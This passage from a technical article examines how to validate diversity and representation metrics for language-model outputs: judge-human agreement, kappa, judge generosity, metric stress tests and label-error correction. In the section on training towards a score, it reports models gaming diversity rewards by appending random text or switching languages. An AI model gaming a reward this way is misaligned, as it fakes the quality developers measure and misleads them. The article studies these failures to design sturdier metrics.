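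One possible reason is list length. The sample lists in the simplest example prompts contain about 20 names each, and the critique examples end with the same lists, so Flan-PaLM probably wrote longer lists after seeing them. Longer lists tend to have higher entropy, but a rater may not find 20 names much more diverse than ten. Raters may also have counted attributes that the metrics ignored, such as age or nationality. Or they may have used the scale differently in the two trials, since nobody compared the two methods directly. Showing raters both answers side by side would test this last explanation, and matching the lists for length would test the first.

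### Diversity or helpfulness

Across the seven methods, the average human scores for diversity and helpfulness correlate at 0.99 (also calculated from the published table). The correlation is still 0.98 without the two methods that barely changed anything, so those two don't explain it.

The raters may have formed one overall impression and used it to rate both helpfulness and diversity. But the two qualities may also have increased together. If someone asks for a few chemists, an answer that names ten is both more helpful and more diverse than one that names none. Averages for whole methods can't show which explanation is right, and they can hide individual pairs on which the two ratings differed.

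Results for the 125 prompts about culture suggest that raters could distinguish diversity from helpfulness. On requests for cities, recipes or songs, critique and vote scored 0.760 for helpfulness but 0.473 for diversity. Raters called the two answers equally diverse in 39% of ratings and equally helpful in 16%. These differences make it less likely that raters always based both ratings on one overall impression, though one rating may still have influenced the other.

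The automated metrics could not score prompts for things such as cities, recipes and songs, because these have no gender or ethnicity to look up. Any evidence that the metrics are valid therefore covers only requests for people. The methods also ranked differently in human ratings for these prompts than for requests for people. Critique and vote with examples scored highest by a wide margin, at 1.087, while plain examples, which worked well for people, scored only 0.077. All the plain examples were lists of people, so the model apparently learned little from them about how to vary cities or songs.

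### Agreement on gender and on culture

More recent studies report how strongly automated scores and human ratings agreed. None of them scored the demographic diversity of whole answers, so they are evidence about particular steps, such as labelling a character or judging a cultural detail.

Many use Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on the gender of the main character in 90 of 100 stories, and each labels 90% of the characters as women. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

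Feng and colleagues checked both gender labels and cultural ratings. They had 116 people label the gender of the main characters in 360 stories and news reports. Agreement among these people, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 depending on the language. Kappa between the software and the people's majority label ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. The software matched the majority label in 91% of English texts and about 82% of French and Chinese ones.

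Agreement was much lower on cultural relevance. In 624 ratings by 39 people, weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.376 between people and 0.280 between the model judge and people. On a scale from 1 to 7, two people rating the same marker differed by 1.8 points on average, and the judge differed from people by 2.1. Two ratings chosen at random would differ by about 2.3. The judge was still better than chance, since its scores matched people's more closely than shuffled scores did.

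The instructions probably explain part of the contrast. The people labelling gender had to ignore names and occupations and use only pronouns, titles, grammar or direct statements, and they had six worked examples of difficult cases. The people rating cultural relevance had a definition and three practice items, but relied on their own sense of the culture. A strict rule makes agreement easier partly by excluding clues that ordinary readers would use. High agreement on gender therefore shows that people and software can apply the rule, but not that the labels match readers' impressions.

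Human raters also checked only part of the cultural score. Feng and colleagues measured how much better a marker fits its own context than two others, but people rated only its fit with its own context, so nobody checked the judge's ratings for the other two contexts.

### When a judge sees stereotypes everywhere

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, found a similar difference between attributes. It examined whether ChatGPT responds differently to users with different names. For example, "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a woman who asks for "ece" projects gets ideas for teaching children and a man gets ideas for circuits, the two responses may reflect a harmful stereotype.

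The researchers used a model to compare pairs of responses and checked its labels against those of human raters. They balanced the raters by gender for questions about gender and by racial identity for questions about race. The model's ratings correlated strongly with the raters' average for gender stereotypes, but less strongly for racial stereotypes. The model also did less well at labelling features of the responses, such as simpler language, and its labels sometimes indicated differences that people did not see.

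The judge's instructions strongly affected its labels. At first, the instructions stated which group had received each response, and the judge labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When the researchers swapped the groups, it often labelled the reversed pair harmful too, contradicting its first label. They then hid which group had received each response and asked which assignment of responses to groups, if any, would be stereotypical. They also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. These changes reduced the false alarms.

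If a diversity judge labels a character as a token when she is described as Korean, an evaluator can change only her nationality and see whether the label changes. If the judge gives both versions that label, it may be responding to the mention of ethnicity rather than the character's role. The evaluator doesn't need human ratings to find this fault.

### Judges that are too generous

Model judges can also give higher scores than people. In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) asked seven small open models to adapt American maths problems for Indian readers. Five people from different parts of India rated the cultural relevance of 50 adaptations per model, from 0 (no adaptation) to 5 (nothing left to improve). Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, acted as judges. The table shows the average scores.

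| Model that adapted the problems | People | Llama as judge | Mistral as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.68 | 3.18 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.53 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.32 | 3.07 | 3.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.24 | 3.56 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.98 | 3.40 | 3.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.93 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.75 | 2.71 | 3.21 |

The two automated judges' average scores were 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than the human raters'. Each of the five people gave every model a lower average than either judge did, so the gap wasn't due to one strict rater.

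Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores can correct uniform generosity, but not the errors these two judges made in comparing models. Mistral's averages all fall between 3.17 and 3.35, so it hardly distinguished the best model from the worst. Llama gave the worst model the lowest score, but across the other six models, its averages have a correlation of −0.22 with the human ratings. Neither judge's scores would have helped an evaluator much in choosing a model.

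Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the judges overvalue name changes. In one problem, Billy sells DVDs on a Tuesday. Llama 3.1 8B changed him to Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali, although selling CDs has no particular connection with the festival. A judge that rewards the new name and the festival will miss this lack of connection, as would a count of cultural markers.

The wording of the instructions may have contributed too. The judges' prompt included a sample reply that gave 5 out of 5 on every question, which could have raised their scores. The guide for human raters was also ambiguous, because its examples of a 2 and a 5 both changed only a person's name. The 5 was a problem about sleep in which nothing else needed changing. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.21 to 0.59 depending on the model, so people also had trouble applying the scale.

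### A stronger judge and a narrower question

Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, found much closer agreement. They asked models to decide whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture and explain why, then had GPT-5 score the explanations. Three trained annotators checked 400 responses. On whether the decision was correct, kappa was 0.82 between annotators and 0.79 between GPT-5 and the annotators. On the quality of the explanations, GPT-5's scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.72 to 0.81. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, GPT-5 would order two explanations as the annotators did about 76% to 80% of the time.

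GPT-5 is a far more capable judge than the two in *DIWALI*, but its task was also narrower. For some questions, it received a written norm and had to check whether the explanation included every essential part of it. That depends less on the judge's opinion than deciding how Indian a maths problem feels. Because the two studies differ in both model and task, comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the better model.

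An automated judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings and still be too high. If a judge added 0.2 to every human score, the correlation would be 1. Evaluators should therefore report the average difference between the judge's scores and the human scores along with the correlation.

The judge and the annotators disagreed strongly on 78 of the 400 responses. In 38% of these cases, the difficulty was a fine distinction between subgroups, such as a norm that applies to one ethnic or religious community but not to the whole country. In 32%, cultural norms conflicted and the judge failed to identify which one took priority. In 24%, the length of an explanation affected judgements of its coherence.

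Adjusting for length raised the correlation for coherence from 0.75 to 0.81. Vo and Koyejo do not describe testing this adjustment on new responses, so some of the gain may be specific to the original 400. Length is easy to measure, but mistakes about subgroups are harder to correct. They also matter more for diversity, because a judge that treats a country as one culture can miss the variation that an evaluator wants to find.

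### Agreeing with an average is easier

A model judge can agree with people almost as often as they agree with one another. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained models to write stories that vary in genre, tone, style and names. To check their model judge, they had people label 100 stories. Overall, people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time.

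These averages combine diversity labels with easier questions about quality, such as whether the story is complete, and people always agreed on the quality questions. For genre, tone and style alone, people agreed with each other 84.8% of the time, and the judge's labels matched theirs 85.4% of the time. These percentages don't adjust for chance agreement, which is higher if most of the stories belong to a few genres.

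The judge's small lead doesn't mean it labels stories better than a person. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared the judge with the combined human label, which evens out individual mistakes. Suppose three people each label a story's tone correctly 90% of the time, with only two tones to choose from and independent errors. Any two of them agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Their majority label is correct 97% of the time, so a judge that is also right 90% of the time agrees with it 88% of the time. The judge then appears six points better than each person, although it is equally accurate. A fair comparison would test each person against the majority of the others, and the judge against majorities of the same size.

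Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also asked three people to rate sets of five stories for quality and diversity on a scale of 1 to 5. The table compares three training methods. The automated score is the average of the rewards for varying genre, tone, style and names.

| Training method | Human quality | Human diversity | Automated diversity | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivLM (their own) | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.705 | 0.226 |
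| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.638 | 0.236 |
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.380 | 0.135 |

DDPO's stories were nearly as diverse as DivLM's by the automated score and slightly more diverse by embedding distance, but people rated their diversity much lower. Fewer than 2% of DDPO's stories were complete, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that poor quality may have lowered the diversity ratings, much as ratings of helpfulness and diversity may have overlapped in Lahoti and colleagues' study. But people gave DivLM and DQO almost the same score for quality and very different scores for diversity, so the diversity ratings didn't just reflect quality.

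Whether quality should affect a diversity rating depends on what the rating is meant to measure. Five unfinished stories in five genres vary in genre, but a reader looking for five usable ideas will find fewer. An automated count and a human rating can differ and both be right if the count measures variety in the text and the rating measures the variety a reader can use.

### When people disagree with each other

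The kappas from Feng and colleagues and from Vo and Koyejo show that the judge usually agreed with people where people agreed with each other.

| Judgement | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Main character's gender | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Whether a cultural decision is correct | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Relevance of a cultural marker | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Part of this pattern is a mathematical limit. Suppose that each rating consists of a view that all raters share plus random individual variation. If ratings by two people have a correlation of ρ, a judge that reproduced the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of only √ρ with one person's ratings. Its correlation with the average of k people would be

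√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

The correlation between an automated score and human ratings is limited by how well the raters agree with each other. If the correlation between two raters (ρ) is 0.5, the limit is 0.71 for one rater's scores and 0.87 for the average of three raters. If ρ is 0.2, the limits are 0.45 and 0.65. With three raters, a correlation of 0.6 could be nearly the best possible result when ρ is 0.2 but mediocre when ρ is 0.5. Recruiting more raters raises this limit, whichever automated judge is used.

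Disagreement among human raters explains only part of the judge's low agreement with them in Feng and colleagues' study. Under the same assumptions, a perfect judge could have reached a kappa of about 0.55 with individual raters, but the actual judge reached 0.28.

These calculations also assume that raters disagree only because of random variation around a shared view. That assumption fails when groups of raters see a text differently. If half the raters give a story 1 out of 5 for diversity and the other half give it 5, a judge that gives it 3 matches the average but not any rater's score.

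## Testing whether a metric measures what it claims

Agreement with human raters is weak evidence when the raters misjudge each group's share or disagree with one another. An evaluator can instead write texts whose makeup is known in advance and check whether the metric scores them correctly. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, set out the general method. They pick one quantity that controls diversity, collect texts at different values of it, and measure the rank correlation between those values and the metric's scores. They studied variety of wording and ideas, as did most researchers who followed them, so their results don't apply to gender or religion, though an evaluator can use the same design for those.

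An evaluator can run five tests on a metric of representation. Their order matters because a later result is hard to interpret if the metric has failed an earlier test.

| Test | What the evaluator changes | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known makeup | The share of women in lists of 30 people | The score doesn't rise at every step towards the target, or doesn't fall beyond it |
| 2. Irrelevant changes | Length, order, fluency or wording, with the same mix of people | The score moves as much as it would if the share of women changed by ten percentage points |
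| 3. Separate clues | Only the names, or only the cultural details | The score depends mostly on a clue that the metric isn't supposed to rely on |
| 4. Agreed differences | Nothing; the metric compares texts that informed people agree differ | The metric picks the wrong text more often than a typical member of the panel |
| 5. Cheating | Identity labels or token characters, added on purpose | The score rises although representation, as the metric defines it, has not improved |

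### Lists with a known share of women

For the first test, the evaluator writes lists of 30 people with 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 women and runs the whole measurement on the raw text. If the target is equal shares, entropy should rise from 0 to 1 bit as the number of women increases. Testing only the formula would miss most errors, which come from finding and labelling people.

Some labelling errors show up only above 50%, so it is worth continuing. Suppose everyone on the lists is Chinese, and the software mislabels 43% of the women and 13% of the men, as genderize.io did. If p is the true share of women, the measured share is on average 0.13 + 0.44p. The table shows the resulting entropy when the evaluator pools many such lists.

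| Women in the list (%) | True entropy (bits) | Measured entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.99 |

The metric gives a list of 30 women a higher score than an evenly split list, and the measured score peaks when 84% of the people are women. An evaluator who tested only up to 50% women and checked only the direction of change would still pass the metric, because the score rises at every step in that range.

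In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) built a similar scale for variety of ideas. They had GPT-4 Turbo write four sentences from the same few words, such as "dog", "couple" and "park", then replaced some of the sentences with paraphrases of others. The table shows how three metrics scored the resulting sets.

| Set of four sentences | Vendi score (embeddings) | Distance to nearest neighbour | Entropy of word pairs |
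|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate sentences | 2.01 | 20.1 | 9.52 |
| Three, one of them also paraphrased | 1.76 | 12.4 | 9.42 |
| Two, each with one paraphrase | 1.60 | 3.1 | 9.60 |
| Two, one of them with two paraphrases | 1.55 | 9.5 | 9.66 |

Only the Vendi score falls at every step. Zhang and colleagues report that all their metrics fell as the paraphrases increased, but the entropy of word pairs ended higher than it began. The nearest-neighbour metric goes wrong in the third row, where every sentence has a near-copy. Applied to gender, it would give a list of 15 women and 15 men the worst possible score, because everyone shares a gender with someone else on the list.

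A scale like this helps only if it varies what the metric claims to measure. Tevet and Berant showed this by testing the same metrics in two ways. In one test they varied a model's temperature, and in the other they asked people to write five responses that differed as much as possible, then to choose one and rephrase it five times. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the quantity varied in each test.

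| What varied | Share of unique phrases | Sentence embeddings | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (replies to a comment) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Ideas (replies to a comment) | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Ideas (story endings) | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Ideas (completing three words) | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Counting unique phrases looks like the best method in the first row but is the worst in the others. The human result for story endings is better than it seems, because when a test has only two levels, high and low, even a metric that separates them perfectly has a rank correlation of about 0.87, unless some scores are tied.

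In Shur-Ofry and colleagues' study, temperature hardly affected the share of women, so someone evaluating representation could make the same mistake by treating high-temperature answers as the "diverse" ones.

### Changes that should make no difference

The second test changes the text but keeps the demographic proportions the same. Three women among ten people should score the same as six among twenty. Reversing a list, adding spelling mistakes or rewording a sentence shouldn't change the score either, unless the rewording removes demographic information. If "she said" becomes "the surgeon said", the new sentence contains less evidence of gender, and a lower score may be correct.

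Bad writing affected every metric in the previous table, so a developer could have reported a gain in diversity when a model had started to write nonsense. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the words of every sentence at random, a score based on phrase overlap rose from 79.5 to 96.8. The Vendi score barely changed in that test (from 2.01 to 2.04), but it rose to 2.63 for grammatical sentences that made no sense.

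Model judges can be sensitive to order. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, and it chose the second set 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order. They then had it score each set separately five times, on a scale of 1 to 5, and averaged the scores. For a judge that compares two texts, the simplest check is to show each pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes.

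Human ratings also need to be tested for whether they measure diversity. In Tevet and Berant's pilot, people gave low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets. Lahoti and colleagues' ratings showed a similar overlap between diversity and helpfulness. To address the problem, Tevet and Berant asked raters to judge the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when they rated diversity. They also found that people struggled to rate more than ten responses at once.

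The evaluator should set the largest acceptable change as a number of people instead of bits. If two of the nine women on a list of 30 were replaced by men, entropy would fall from 0.88 to 0.78 bits. If the list were split about evenly, five or six women would have to be replaced for entropy to fall by the same amount, from 1.00 to 0.90. A fixed tolerance of 0.1 bits would therefore be fairly strict for the first list and very lax for the second.

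### Which clues drive the score

The third test separates clues that usually occur together. In the earlier story about dinner in Lagos, an evaluator can change only the names, so that Carmen and Javier eat jollof rice in Lagos, or only the details, so that Kemi and Tunde eat paella in Seville. A further version changes both. The share of the effect that comes from names is

(S − S_names) / (S − S_both),

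where S is the score of the original and the other two are the scores after each change. Suppose a judge rates how Nigerian the story is on a scale from 1 to 7. The original gets 6, the version with new names 2, and the version with new names and details 1. Names then account for 80% of the effect, and the judge is mostly reading names. If changing the details alone also lowers the rating to 2, the judge is responding to the combination, and neither clue is enough without the other.

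This result is acceptable for a metric meant only to count cultural markers, but not for one meant to measure cultural depth. To test a depth metric, the evaluator should add a version that keeps every name and dish but changes what the family does, for example by having nobody save food for the uncle. If people who know such families find this version less believable but its score stays the same, the metric isn't measuring depth.

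To test a gender metric, the evaluator can use texts in which names and pronouns conflict, such as a story that calls a character Maria but uses "he" throughout. Under the rule that Feng and colleagues gave their raters, the pronoun determines the character's gender. A metric that still counts Maria as a woman is relying on the name despite better evidence in the text. The test needs several names, because the software can misclassify a single unusual name for unrelated reasons.

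### Texts that informed people agree differ

The fourth test uses realistic texts, because constructed ones are simple. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) showed 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers to 22 people. Half of the people said whether a user would see a meaningful difference. The other half judged difference by a definition written for each type of task, which for creative writing covered elements such as plot and genre. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90.

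Embedding distance correlated with the unguided verdicts at 0.78 overall, but at only 0.43 for questions with one right answer, such as "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", compared with 0.82 for questions with several, such as a request for any Spanish-speaking country. This is probably because two responses can explain the same fact in different words, which changes the embedding but not the answer. With only 15 pairs per type of task, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.1 to 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.9, so the difference between the two tasks is only suggestive.

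Model judges that were given the definition for each task did better, with overall correlations between 0.90 and 0.94. Their weakest results were mostly on creative writing, where people also agreed least. For representation, this suggests telling a judge which differences count and testing a metric separately on lists, stories and advice, since a judge that does well on lists of scientists may not be able to assess a story.

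Replacing the panel with a model saves money but weakens the test. Zhang and colleagues had five trained annotators check GPT-4o's choices on 70 pairs, and GPT-4o matched them 80.6% of the time on average. They then tested the metrics against GPT-4o, and the best metric matched it about 81% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo's sentences. If both figures held for the same pairs, the metric could agree with people anywhere from 61% of the time to almost always, depending on whether it made the same mistakes as GPT-4o. If the metric's disagreements with GPT-4o were unrelated to GPT-4o's disagreements with people, the metric would agree with people about 69% of the time.

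The panel for a test of representation should know the groups concerned well enough to tell, for instance, wedding stories that use only dominant-caste surnames from stories that use a mix. The evaluator keeps the pairs on which nearly all panelists agree and reports how many were discarded. Discarding hard pairs makes every metric look better. This also helped Zhang and colleagues' results, because they left out pairs that GPT-4o had rated less than half a point apart.

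### Cheating on purpose

In the fifth test, the evaluator tries to raise the score with superficial edits. For example, the evaluator could add one sentence, "Nine women sat in the waiting room," to a story in which nine male surgeons do all the work. If the software counts the women, gender entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit. The evaluator could also write "a Korean surgeon" where nothing else in the story depends on it, or end an essay with a list of names from many countries.

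Whether the waiting-room sentence exposes a fault depends on what the metric is claimed to measure. The story now contains nine women, so the result is correct if the metric is claimed only to count who appears, but the metric has failed if it is claimed to measure how prominent or well portrayed women are. One remedy is to report a second score for characters who speak or make decisions, and then try to cheat that score too.

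A metric can also mislead when no one is trying to game it. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) found that women outnumbered men in the biographies and personas that models wrote for various occupations, but that the words describing women and men still differed in stereotyped ways. A head count would have recorded the greater number of women but missed the stereotypes. Their method, GAS(P), therefore compares how models portray different groups when the prompt doesn't specify a group.

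Averages offer another way to cheat. To summarise gender bias across 106 occupations, Chen, Zhan and colleagues averaged the differences between the share of men in a model's stories and the share in a benchmark:

(1/N) × Σ (model's share − benchmark share).

Positive and negative differences cancel when the metric averages them across occupations. A model with 40 percentage points too few men among plumbers and 40 too many among nurses scores zero, the same as a model that gets both right. The average is reasonable for showing whether a model over-represents men or women overall, which is how the researchers used it, but a developer who tuned a model towards zero could leave every occupation wrong. Averaging the absolute differences prevents them from cancelling.

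### Stability across prompts and formats

A metric can pass all five tests and still support a false claim about a model, because the model may write differently when the prompt changes slightly. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) studied this problem in surveys that compare a model's stated values with those of people in different countries. It tested five leading models of the time on 180 multiple-choice questions, varying whether the options ran in ascending or descending order and whether the model answered with a number or the full text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the human answers of different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

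Khan and colleagues also had models choose between cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six values. The sizes of these effects are hard to interpret because the printed formula multiplies each group's average by that group's share of the sample before subtracting. When the groups differ in size, the formula can give a large effect even if their averages are equal.

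Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns a claim by other researchers that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. They had the model compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

These were surveys with fixed options, so we can infer little from them about how unstable results would be for stories or lists. But open-ended prompts can also force a choice. A prompt that requires a character's religion resembles the four-point scale because the model can't leave the religion unspecified.

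Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. They grouped countries by one or two of six dimensions and compared these groups with those based on all six. The groups matched little better than chance, for people as well as models. This is a reason not to infer a model's record on religion or caste from its record on gender.

Their comparison with a human yardstick is useful for open-ended text too. Before claiming that two models differ, an evaluator should compare the gap between them with the variation caused by wording. Suppose five versions of a request give these percentages of women:

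| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20 | 35 | 28 | 42 | 25 | 30 |
| Model Y | 26 | 40 | 35 | 49 | 30 | 36 |

Model Y writes about more women than Model X under every wording. But if one team tested X with the second wording and another tested Y with the first, X would seem to lead by nine points. Both models should therefore be tested with the same set of wordings, including requests for a list, a table and a paragraph.

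The metric may be counting correctly each time despite this variation. The evaluator holds the texts fixed to test the metric, and varies the prompts to test a claim about the model. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance, so that nobody can pick the most striking wording afterwards. They also recommend asking others to look for changes that overturn the result.

### When developers aim at the score

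A metric that works on ordinary text can stop working once developers use it as a goal. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. If answers can score well without having the quality the metric is meant to measure, training tends to make the model write more of them.

In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model to recommend cities and rewarded it for the average embedding distance between its answers. When they sampled 100 answers, two major cities dominated. This can happen because two answers repeated many times can have a higher average distance than 100 different ones. If distance is 0 for identical texts, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposites, 100 completely unrelated answers average 1.00, while 50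 copies each of two opposite answers average 1.01.

The researchers replaced the average with the determinant of the table of similarities. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is zero if they are identical. In a longer list, any exact repeat makes the determinant zero, so for stability they add 1 to each diagonal entry. This version also works for people. If members of the same group have a similarity of 1 and everyone else 0, the determinant equals the product of (1 + nᵢ) over the groups, where nᵢ is the number of people in group i. A list of ten people scores 36 with five women and five men, 20 with one woman and nine men, and 11 with only men.

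Some cheating remained even with a better formula. On maths problems, the quality reward depended only on the final answer, so the model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text to look diverse. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues switched to a reward that scored the whole response. Their method, DQO, raised scores on all six of their own diversity measures. But in Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's comparison, human raters found DQO's stories the least diverse, though Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had developed a rival method.

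*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares a reward for unusual phrases with a reward for different meanings. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after three kinds of training. The last column is the average number of meaningfully different answers on NoveltyBench, a separate benchmark.

| Reward | Unique four-word phrases (%) | Different answers |
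|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 94.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality and unusual phrases | 95.6 | 3.59 |
| Quality and different meanings | 96.0 | 5.49 |

The two diversity rewards score almost equally well in the phrase column, but they differ by nearly two answers on the benchmark. Before any training, the model gave 5.28 different answers, so the phrase reward recovered only part of the diversity that training for quality had removed. On maths problems, models often exploited the phrase reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

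NoveltyBench is not a fully independent check on the last row, because the classifier that rewarded different meanings appears to come from the benchmark's creators. Jain and colleagues compared the NoveltyBench classifier with human judgements and found an overall correlation of only 0.60. A model trained with that classifier could learn its mistakes and get credit for them again on the benchmark.

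Developers can close the loopholes they know about. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a reward that gives credit for diversity only when an answer passes a quality threshold, and subtracts points for excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting. A diversity score for people would need its own penalties, such as one for identity labels that are irrelevant to the story. These penalties don't cover loopholes nobody has thought of, so developers also need measures that weren't used in training.

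In two studies of survey answers, better results on one measure did not mean better results on another. *Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) trained six models on Mexican survey data. Agreement with the average Mexican answer to questions outside the training data improved by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a broader score that also covers differences between groups of Mexicans changed by −0.010. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on posts by different groups with one prompted to answer as a member of each group. The trained model came closer to people's answers on single questions, but the prompted model was marginally better at reproducing how answers to different questions are related, and neither did this well.

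A model tuned on gender and ethnicity separately could still neglect Black women, so the developer should reserve combinations of the two for testing, along with an attribute that the training ignored, such as age.

The held-out set should also include new prompts and a different way of labelling. If training relied on a name classifier, the check can use pronouns and explicit descriptions, or the pairs from the fourth test. A developer who only rewrites the prompt needs the same checks, because asking for "a different" story in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* worked far better for some Indian states than for others. If the training score rises and the held-out scores stay flat, the model has probably learned to score well on the metric without producing more diverse text. Developers also need to limit how often they use the held-out scores, because choosing the best of twenty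 models by those scores also optimises for them.

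## Correcting for labelling errors and reporting the result

Even a metric that passes these tests depends on labels, and some of the labels will be wrong. Evaluators usually can't tell which ones, but if they know how often the labeller makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the share each category would have had if every label were correct.

### From the true share to the observed one

Suppose a model writes 2,000 characters, of whom 100 (5%) are Muslim, and a classifier labels each one as Muslim or not. The classifier correctly labels 80% of the Muslim characters (its sensitivity) and 95% of the others (its specificity). A confusion matrix is a table of true groups against labels.

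| | Muslim | Not Muslim | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Muslim | 80 | 95 | 175 |
| Labelled not Muslim | 20 | 1,805 | 1,825 |
| All | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The observed share is 175 out of 2,000, or 8.75%. The classifier labels 94% of the characters correctly, but it overstates the share of Muslims by three-quarters, and more than half of its Muslim labels are wrong.

If p is the true share, q the observed share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

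q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

The first term is the Muslims whom the classifier finds, and the second is the other people it mistakes for Muslims. Collecting the terms in p gives

q = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp),

and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its uses. In the example, the formula gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 0.05, which is the true 5%.

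The denominator, called Youden's J, is 0.75 here, so any change in the true share looks only three-quarters as large. Characters wrongly labelled as Muslim also add a nearly constant amount to the observed share, which makes relative changes look even smaller. If a developer raised the share of Muslim characters fivefold, from 2% to 10%, the observed share would less than double, from 6.5% to 12.5%.

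Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the true share. With these error rates, the classifier overstates true shares below 20% and understates those above 20%.

Researchers often publish precision and recall instead. Recall is another name for sensitivity, but precision is the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct, and it changes with the makeup of the text. The classifier above has a precision of 46% when 5% of characters are Muslim and 94% when half are. Shieh and colleagues report 98.0% precision and 97.0% recall for gender references in 4,600 generated texts. These overall figures are good, but they can't be used to correct the share of non-binary characters, for whom the error rates may be different.

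### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose every character belongs to one group, and the classifier mislabels 10% of them as members of a second group. The true entropy is zero, but the measured entropy is 0.47 bits, nearly half the maximum for two groups. Labelling error also inflates entropy when each answer is scored separately. If each man in a list of ten men has a 10% chance of being labelled a woman, the list's measured entropy averages 0.38 bits.

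Errors can also lower entropy, particularly when a labeller tends to assign members of small groups to the largest one. The next table shows how an imaginary labeller labels the members of three groups.

| | True A (%) | True B (%) | True C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 95 | 20 | 30 |
| Labelled B | 3 | 75 | 10 |
| Labelled C | 2 | 5 | 60 |

If the true shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, the observed share of A is 0.95 × 70 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.30 × 10 = 73.5%. The other two observed shares are 18.1% and 8.4%, and the labelling errors lower the measured entropy from 1.16 to 1.07 bits.

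*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) writes this relation as a matrix equation, in which the expected counts of labels equal the confusion matrix times the true counts. An evaluator who knows the matrix and the observed shares can solve the three equations for the true shares by multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of the matrix. The evaluator should then calculate the score from the corrected shares. If the labeller can answer "unknown", the matrix needs a row for that answer and a column for unmarked people. Otherwise, a group that the labeller often leaves unlabelled will still look too small.

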